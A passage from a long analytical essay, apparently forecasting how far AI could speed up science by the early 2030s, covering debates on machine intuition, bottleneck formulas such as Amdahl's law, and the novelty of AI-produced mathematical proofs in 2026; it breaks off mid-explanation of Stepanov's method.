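There is also some evidence that programs without bodies can do a modest kind of abduction. Zahavy counts the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that looks for short programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in the second edition of the test. That is a low score on small puzzles, and the program had some basic knowledge built in. Zahavy could fairly object that the puzzles leave out the physical simulation he cares about. But he presents compression and abduction as rivals, and in this case compression produced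 a little abduction.

*The Socratic PAUSE* describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. In his scheme, a confirmed hypothesis could be a new case under existing rules, as the hypothesis that Neptune existed was. His claim is strongest for new rules, which are also what human scientists produce least often.

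### Knowing more than we can tell

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a famous account of intuition at work in *Science and Method* (1908). He had been studying a new class of functions and had put the problem aside to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing he had been thinking just before seemed to lead to the idea. He felt certain at once, went on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

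Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those which appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He thought invention consisted of choosing well among these combinations. This is very close to the recombination reply, which also holds that the choice is the difficult part. The sense of beauty is a useful but fallible filter, since Poincaré admitted that such illuminations are sometimes false and noticed that the false ones would have been elegant if they had been true.

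Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, turned this kind of observation into a theory. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how, and Polanyi thought that scientists recognise a promising problem in much the same way. An old puzzle from Plato holds that if you know what you are looking for, there is nothing to discover, and if you don't, you won't recognise it when you find it. Polanyi used his idea to answer the puzzle, arguing that good researchers sense something hidden before they can describe it.

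On this view, great discoveries depend on tacit judgement, which scientists can't put into words. Language models learn mainly from what people write, so they would miss the part of science that matters most.

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence that written science leaves a lot out. He studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and each needed contact with people who had already built one. Results can also go unwritten. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says he never wrote down the best theorem of his mathematical career, beyond an informal remark at the foot of a slide. His second best was surprisingly easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right, which suggests that a finished proof does not always show where the hard work was done.

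The weak step in this argument is the inference that machines can't learn intuition because scientists can't state it. Nobody has managed to write down the rules for recognising a face either, but programs now do it well because they learn from examples. A model may also pick up tacit judgement from the traces it leaves in text. A mathematician who can't explain her taste still shows it in the problems she chooses, the conjectures she drops and what she calls interesting in a referee's report.

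The main constraint on teaching AI research taste is the supply of examples. A face-recognition program learns from millions of labelled photographs. A scientist makes perhaps a few dozen major decisions about what to work on in a career, often learns years later whether they were right, and seldom publishes the failures. Even if research taste is learnable in principle, there may be too little data, or the wrong kind, for AI to learn it soon.

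### Move 37 and Melvin

People who credit machines with learned intuition usually point, as Kohli does, to AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo played it in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go professional Lee Sedol. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play the move, and that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and lost the game. Lee said he had thought that AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

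Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, says that people have misunderstood move 37. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese of his MIT Technology Review essay on the subject. AlphaGo had a network that had learned from human games which moves an expert would probably play. Graepel calls this AlphaGo's intuition, and it put the chance of an expert playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The network alone would never have chosen the move, but a separate search procedure built a tree of thousands of possible continuations and found that the move led to a better position.

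Even with Graepel's correction, AlphaGo still relied on learned judgement, because no search can follow a game of Go to the end along every branch. It used its networks to estimate which side stood better in the positions its search reached. At move 37, after a long calculation, its learned judgement about positions outweighed its learned judgement about what experts do. Poincaré's account likewise combines search and judgement, since his unconscious mind generated combinations and his sense of beauty judged them.

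Graepel's complaint about language models is almost the reverse of Zahavy's, because he thinks they have only intuition and do not deliberate. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, he says, it is still predicting the next word, only for longer. He also says that models keep no explicit record of beliefs and doubts, do not separate knowledge from its use, and often invent their explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all of this is true of people too, and asked whether he himself would count as able to reason. Duvenaud has a point, since Poincaré had no record of the steps behind his insight on the omnibus either. Graepel answered that people reason well only with pen and paper and the discipline of scientific method, and Duvenaud replied that developers could give language models similar tools.

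Graepel has a commercial interest in the question because he has founded a London company to work on AI reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). But two researchers from the same laboratory disagree about whether language models have too little intuition or too much, which suggests that "intuition" is too vague a word to settle what the models lack.

In a second well-known case, human intuition was part of the problem. Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, and his colleagues wanted to entangle three photons in a complicated way but could not find an arrangement of equipment that would do it. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin, which combined mirrors, beam splitters and other components at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept the ones that came closer to what the physicists wanted. It added useful arrangements to its set of components so that it could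 build on them. Melvin found a solution, which the group later carried out in the laboratory.

In *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016), Krenn and colleagues observed that designs by their program, Melvin, made heavy use of unfamiliar and asymmetrical techniques. Physicists tend to look for symmetrical arrangements that make sense to them, and this preference, which the program lacked, had steered them away from the answer. Poincaré, guided by his sense of beauty, would probably have made the same mistake.

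Krenn's group later worked out why one of Melvin's more puzzling designs succeeded, and found in that one example a general way of producing entanglement. By the definition used here, the deep insight was theirs, though they would probably not have had it then without the program.

Wolf calls move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go, and says an Einstein of Go would have invented the game. His argument also applies to Melvin, because Krenn's group told the program which quantum state to look for. Both programs show that a machine can beat expert intuition at finding answers to questions it was given.

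### Science as a shared practice

Some philosophers attribute insight to communities more than to individual minds. Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), argued that scientific objectivity comes from criticism. Scientists criticize each other's claims from different points of view, and a claim earns its standing by surviving that criticism. On this account, even a brilliant idea becomes knowledge only when a community takes it up, and the community also decides which questions matter.

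Sceptics also argue that AI works on material that people have selected, cleaned and organised for it. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) makes this point about the year's mathematical results in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*. He calls the results a real achievement, but notes that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of human work on them. Melvin's box of parts is a smaller example.

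AI does depend on other people's work, but so do human scientists. Einstein's problem came from Newton's physics and electromagnetism, Stark prompted him to work on it, and Grossmann supplied the geometry. If such dependence ruled out deep insight, nobody would ever have had one. The argument is stronger as a claim about who decides whether a field adopts an idea. An AI might propose a new concept, but physicists would still have to argue about it, teach it and build experiments around it before it changed the questions their field asks. *The Socratic PAUSE* adds that someone has to be accountable for relying on a claim, and assigns that duty to people. Both points concern what happens after an idea is proposed, so an AI could still have the idea first.

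### Current models and any possible AI

Most of these critics' claims are about current language models, not all AI. Wolf expects AI systems to be yes-men "if we just continue on current trends". Zahavy restricts his "no" to current language models and proposes a way to overcome their limits. Graepel has founded a company to build the kind of reasoning he finds missing. Polanyi's argument, if it holds at all, applies to systems that learn only from text.

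The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Zahavy quotes on Einstein, does make the stronger claim. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argued that no computer could have human mathematical understanding. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose held that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so she must be doing something that no set of rules can do. The standard objection is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent. If an enormously complicated set of rules described her own reasoning, she would have no way of knowing that. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it.

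The claim about current models matters most for the early 2030s. If they lack something essential, the forecast depends on how soon developers supply it, and 2030 to 2033 is only three to seven years away. A remedy in 2028 could affect science by then, but one in 2035 would be too late, even if it showed that sceptics were wrong about AI in general. In the argument that followed Graepel's essay, one critic granted that language models had not yet produced a powerful new scientific theory, but blamed current methods of reinforcement learning and thought better ones would fix the problem. Graepel thinks the design itself has to change. If the critic is right, the remedy could come soon, but it is harder to predict when a new design would arrive.

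Developers now combine language models with search, code and proof checkers, and AlphaGo and Melvin beat human intuition without using a language model. A limit on language models may therefore not limit the systems that contain them. Zahavy thinks that so far it does, and finds the same gap in two of the most advanced discovery systems. He argues that Sakana AI's The AI Scientist recombines existing concepts to improve a score, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also needs a measure of success to guide it, which Einstein did not have.

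Neither Wolf nor Zahavy appears to have publicly revised his view since the summer of 2026. 爱范儿's Chinese news article *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind presented Zahavy's paper that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By then, an OpenAI model had produced a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about half a century. The conference version of Zahavy's paper, *Position: LLMs can't jump*, has the same abstract as the January text.

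Wolf partly anticipated such results. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this would not be a paradigm shift. He suggested that a paradigm shift in mathematics would mean connecting unrelated fields in a way that opened a fruitful new one. His remark that language models had not yet generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts has held up less well, since the proofs of 2026 are certainly new knowledge.

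## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Some researchers would still expect only a modest acceleration even if developers overcame every limit that Wolf and Zahavy describe and AI systems began to have thousands of deep insights. Somebody has to test each idea, and the cells in an experiment don't grow faster because the experimenter is cleverer. Other scientists then have to notice the idea, check it and build on it.

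Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think that AI could even slow science down.

### More lanes before the toll booth

Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between the growing number of papers and the flat rate of discovery the "production-progress paradox". Some of their evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later researchers cite them without also citing the older work behind them. The number of breakthroughs has therefore stayed roughly constant while the literature has grown exponentially. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the early ones about as important as the later ones, although research had far more people and money by the end of the period.

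Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures are rough. Citation habits change, and AlphaFold did not count as disruptive by the citation test. They think it is very clear that a given amount of research effort now yields less progress, but less clear whether science as a whole has slowed.

The usual explanation for the slowdown is that scientists make the easy discoveries first, which MacAskill and Moorhouse build into their formula. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can at best explain slowdowns within fields, since better tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own. They suspect that the sheer number of papers is part of the problem. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and Chu and Evans found that when a field publishes a great many, attention goes to the ones that are already famous. Universities also count publications, which encourages scientists to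 choose safe projects because those produce more papers. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, said he wouldn't get a university job today because he wouldn't seem productive enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using AI to write papers faster is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. The extra lanes don't get more cars through. This is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, because they think more research can make matters worse, whereas in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula it always adds something to progress.

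The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. The number of papers grew during the same century in which the remaining problems may have become harder, so the two causes are hard to separate. The argument also assumes that the readers are human. An AI system could read every paper in a field, including those nobody cites, and might find good ideas that people have overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because existing search tools such as Google Scholar seem to have concentrated attention further.

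They also expect AI to fill the literature with errors. Even before today's language models, scientists' mistakes with machine learning had caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Roberts and colleagues examined over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Referees rarely look at a paper's code, and a faulty result can survive for years, whereas a software company that ships a faulty product loses customers. AI could help find such errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like developers to build tools for this instead of more programs that summarise the literature.

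### Good predictions from bad theories

Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the positions of the planets very well. When a prediction failed, they added an epicycle, a small extra circle in the planet's path. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the Sun-centred model was about as accurate and won because it was simpler. They fear that AI will produce the equivalent of epicycles in every field, making predictions so good that nobody sees a need to replace the theory. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravitation.

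Pursuing accuracy can lead to a better theory, at least when the person also wants an explanation. Copernicus kept epicycles in his own system. Johannes Kepler replaced them with ellipses, partly because he refused to accept a small mismatch with the best observations of Mars, and his tables were then far more accurate than anyone else's.

AI could also solve a field's problems without leaving behind people who understand the solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the mathematician William Thurston, who early in his career proved many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers). Mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and the field emptied, although he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems,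 not for understanding other people's. If AI proves the theorems that attract newcomers, the same could happen in many fields at once.

One commenter objected that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are forecasting something very different. The objection is fair for the part about epicycles, because an AI that could think of the Sun-centred system would not prolong the old one. It is weaker against the argument about careers and attention, because universities could go on counting papers however good the AI is.

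### What AI can't yet take over

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had joined the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani to found STABL, a research organisation that studies such bottlenecks. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), charts people's views by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. People in one corner expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Those in the opposite corner treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The founders place themselves in a third corner, with people who take both AI and the obstacles seriously, and they think too few people are there.

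Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptics should also ask what prevents drug developers from testing more on computers and how regulators could work differently. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, but they don't treat the present pace as permanent.

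Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In an early test, they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. The agents fell short even though most AI experiments run on computers and they had no cells to grow or patients to recruit. But this is a first result, developers improve the agents every few months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

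### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Let p be the share of research time that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster it makes that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the part AI leaves alone, plus p/s for the rest. So the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-month project consists of seven months of reading, calculating and writing and three months of waiting for laboratory results, p is 0.7. An AI that works 100 times as fast as a person cuts the seven months to about two days, but the three months of waiting remain, so the project goes only about 3.3 times as fast. An AI a million times as fast as a person would barely change that figure. A tenfold acceleration requires p above 0.9.

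| Share of time that AI speeds up (p) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 times human speed at the lower end. At that speed, even if AI took over 99% of a project, the whole project would go less than 10 times as fast.

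Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Benjamin Jones treats the averaging rule behind it as one case of a more general model of research, in which laboratories can also shift money between tasks. Suppose AI takes over half of a laboratory's tasks at no cost. By Amdahl's law, the work goes twice as fast. But the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on the other half, which doubles the resources for those tasks and halves the time they take, so the total gain is fourfold. Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration is possible if AI takes over about half of the research tasks that people now do, provided that machines become almost infinitely productive at everything they do. If AI takes over only a quarter, the limit is fourfold.

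Which figure applies depends on what the laboratory is waiting for. With more money, a laboratory can hire more technicians or buy a second microscope, but it still has to wait for its mice to age.

Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks in research are about as severe as Amdahl's law implies. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied how the output of research teams depends on their members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical field was close to what the law implies. This support is indirect because the study varied the people, not the machines. Jones, an economist, also points out that his computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they did before computers.

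### Weak links

Economists call an essential task that holds back all the others a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart after launch in 1986 because those seals had stiffened in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this to AI. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument by the managing editor of the journal that published it, also reports that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years,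 through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. None of these technologies changed the long-run rate, though growth might have fallen without them.

How much would the economy gain if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed? The answer from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where c is the share of costs that goes on those tasks and σ (sigma) measures how easily other tasks can stand in for the ones AI can't do. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and this becomes the bottleneck formula for an infinitely fast AI, with a share of cost in place of a share of time. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think substitution is harder than that and set σ at 0.3. They suppose that tasks done by thinking account for a third of the economy. Doing all of them infinitely well would then raise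 output by less than a fifth.

This is a one-time gain from automating a fixed set of tasks. The gains are much larger if automation keeps spreading to new tasks, as it has in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their existing machines, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. With other assumptions about substitution, the figure can be as low as 57%. They used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call a heroic measurement. Still, the estimate suggests that how many research tasks AI can do will matter more than how well it does a few of them.

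Weak links don't guarantee slow growth. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across business in general, income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. They regard the two cases as extremes.

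Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wide gap between the two camps mainly to economists seeing weak links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even the faster simulation too slow and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. So part of this dispute is about when automation will arrive, and would remain even if everyone accepted the formula.

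### The limits Amodei accepts

Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example of thinking that often ignores bottlenecks. This is unfair, because Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and lists five things that would limit what it could do.

The first limit is the speed of the physical world, since animal experiments can take months and human ones years. Another is missing data, and in biology the problem is more often quality than quantity. When Amodei measured proteins, he could not tell which cells they came from. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict. He thinks even a very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose constraints, such as the law on clinical trials and the regulations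 or misplaced fears that he thinks have held back nuclear power. The last limit is the laws of physics, the only one he treats as absolute.

Amodei still arrives at about tenfold, mainly because he thinks scientists can pursue many discoveries at once. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views are compatible because the number of projects can grow without any single project getting shorter. The bottleneck formula gives the time one project takes. If every project still took five years but ten times as many ran side by side, results would eventually arrive ten times as often, with no change in p.

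This is a good answer to the claim that the formula limits science as a whole. But running ten times as many projects takes far more laboratories, animals and patients, unless AI chooses so well that most experiments become unnecessary. It also brings no extra results until the first projects finish, and five-year projects that start in 2029 will finish in 2034. Project length therefore matters more for 2030 to 2033 than it does in Amodei's longer forecast.

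### How far p could rise by the early 2030s

Amodei gives no value for p, but a hypothetical project shows what his proposals would have to achieve. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: two years of thinking, two of experiments on cells and animals, five of trials in people, and one of waiting for permissions and money. If AI does only the thinking, p starts at 0.2. Each row of the table adds another change, and halving a stage counts as raising p by half of that stage's share of the ten years.

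| Change, on top of those above | Length of project | p | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the thinking 100 times as fast | 8.0 years | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Simulation replaces half the laboratory work | 7.0 years | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Parallel experiments halve the laboratory work that remains | 6.5 years | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Better drugs halve the length of trials | 4.0 years | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Reorganised institutions cut the waiting by three-quarters | 3.3 years | 0.68 | 3.0 |

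Together, the five changes bring a threefold acceleration. Amodei envisages developing a drug in about one year from start to finish, which would be a tenfold acceleration. Most of the discoveries he counts are new laboratory tools, which need no trials in patients, so the same assumptions give them about a 6.4-fold acceleration. His forecast is therefore much more plausible for biological tools than for the cures he hopes will follow.

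Better simulation has already replaced some laboratory work, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of many proteins. Simulating a whole liver or tumour is much harder, because the program has to learn from measurements that laboratories can collect only as fast as tissue grows, and researchers have to check its predictions against real tissue. A gain of 0.1 in p by 2033 is therefore fairly optimistic for drugs. The gain could be larger for materials or engineering, where researchers understand the physics better.

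Robots could help with the experiments that remain. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one participant argues that humanlike robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on people. A robot can work 168 hours a week and a technician about 40, which alone gives a factor of four. This speeds up handling samples but not waiting for cells to divide. Running experiments side by side saves time only when none of them needs another's result. A gain of 0.05 seems achievable by the early 2030s, and the larger benefit would be that laboratories could run more projects.

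Trials have the most room for improvement. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He is right about the statistics, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which by his count were approved in nine months and should have taken about two. But the virus was spreading so fast that the trials recorded enough infections within months. Researchers testing a drug against Alzheimer's disease have to wait while patients decline, however few patients they need. The gain of 0.25 in the table might be possible for a very effective drug against a fast-moving disease. For slow diseases, the gain by 2033 is likely to be close to zero, partly because many of the trials that finish by then will test drugs that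 chemists have already designed.

Institutions could in principle reorganise quickly, as regulators did during the pandemic, but ordinary reform is slower. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and productivity surged only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a similar comparison with computers, which were common in offices for years before they showed up in the productivity figures. For p to gain even the 0.075 in the last row by 2033, regulators and funders would have to start changing their procedures within the next few years.

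Institutions can also lower p. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, describes how publishers now need more human effort to check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Suppose p is 0.7, s is 100, and checking takes a tenth of a project's time. If AI-generated papers double the checking time, the acceleration falls from 3.3 to 2.5.

Another participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a way around these bottlenecks. That is reasonable, since a clever enough AI might find a shortcut that nobody has listed. But a shortcut in biology would itself need testing, and regulators would have to learn to trust it before it could replace a trial.

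## Whether AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 needed new ideas

Mathematicians don't have to wait for animal experiments or regulatory approval, so experiments and institutions slow AI less in mathematics than in almost any other field. If hard problems required human insight, that should have been easiest to see in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems settled more than two hundred open problems, including some that experts had expected to take decades. People now argue mostly about how new the ideas in the proofs are.

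### Four grades of novelty

The least original kind of proof applies a known technique, one that specialists already use on similar problems, and succeeds through skill or persistence. A new combination joins published ideas that nobody had joined before, or brings a method into a field where nobody had made it work. A new technique is a step that the literature doesn't contain and that others can reuse on different problems. One example is the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing later adapted it to prove limits on logic and computation.

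The highest grade is a new theory or concept, which is what deep insight means in mathematics. Around 1830, Évariste Galois was studying which polynomial equations have a formula for their solutions. He turned this into a question about the symmetries of the solutions, and mathematicians have studied groups of symmetries ever since.

Judging how new a proof's ideas are takes time, because experts have to know the literature well enough to say that an idea isn't in it, and they can't tell how reusable a technique is until other people have tried it. By the start of December, they had had about six months with the earliest of the 2026 results and only a few days with the latest.

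### The unit-distance counterexample

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best arrangements he knew were grids, scaled so that a distance that occurs unusually often equals one unit. The number of such pairs in these grids grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

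On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that break this limit. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called the construction intimidating. Later, in July, he won the Fields Medal and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI.

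Gowers and Tsimerman were judging the quality of the proof, not the novelty of its ideas. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an introduction to a set of unsolved test problems, ranks the result among AI's highly significant contributions, but classes everything AI had done up to July 2026 as the application of known techniques. Number theorists knew the tools well, but nobody working on unit distances had applied them successfully to that problem, so "new combination" seems a fairer description.

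The approach arguably even counts as a "new technique", because other people reused it so quickly. Thomas Bloom and three colleagues used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper and four others that followed from the May result, including one on how long a computer needs to find the two points furthest apart in a large collection. These researchers seem to have used the model's connection between two fields more than a tool it invented.

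### Two papers that nobody had put together

A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one operation and then another is also an operation in the collection. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. An OpenAI model called Astra constructed a group that isn't sofic.

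This was one of ten results that OpenAI published on August 1, on subjects from sphere packing to cryptography. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. The model produced the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read the proof as he would a human's. He and some colleagues found it less novel than it had looked. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. It concludes that the model made no profound leap and that its strength was "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces". Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time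 elementary".

Thom's description and the magazine's are compatible. The pieces were old, and specialists had had seven years since the second paper to join them. Thom knew one of the two papers as well as anyone could, but Astra found the connection.

Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. OpenAI had also announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording. An uncited idea looks new, so early judgments of novelty tend to be too generous. At Christmas 2025, for example, two amateurs announced that an AI had solved an open Erdős problem, but a few hours later somebody found that Erdős had answered it himself in 1977.

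### The release of October 6

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 that it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release in its first few days for *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, cover about 6% of the problems the model attempted. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

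The most celebrated result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width within that range. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and symmetry then rules out any below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference is at most about √x.

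This "quasi-Riemann" theorem shows that a result can be much more important than it is original. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong result that no one had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one mathematician calls the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On originality, however, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

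In another of the papers, the model succeeded by dropping the approach that people had been trying. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this to fractions by using a particular kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't use such a definition. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

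*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' first responses. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in two of the solutions, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model had used it on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", even though the trick was old. Because the trick is his own, Sauer is a good judge of whether a use of it is surprising.

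Others spoke more generally. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) referred to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but he was imagining what would happen once specialists understood them. Nobody could have read them all in three days. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, had only glanced at the papers and found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

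### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled and that two separate proof checkers found no errors.

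Alpöge explained the division of labour in a letter, much of which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem. In that setting one has to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function that equals zero at every solution, and does so to a high order, roughly in the way that x³ is "more zero" at 0 than x is. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, if one counts each as many times as its order. If there are N solutions and the function vanishes to order m or higher at each, then

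N × m ≤ d, and so N ≤ d / m

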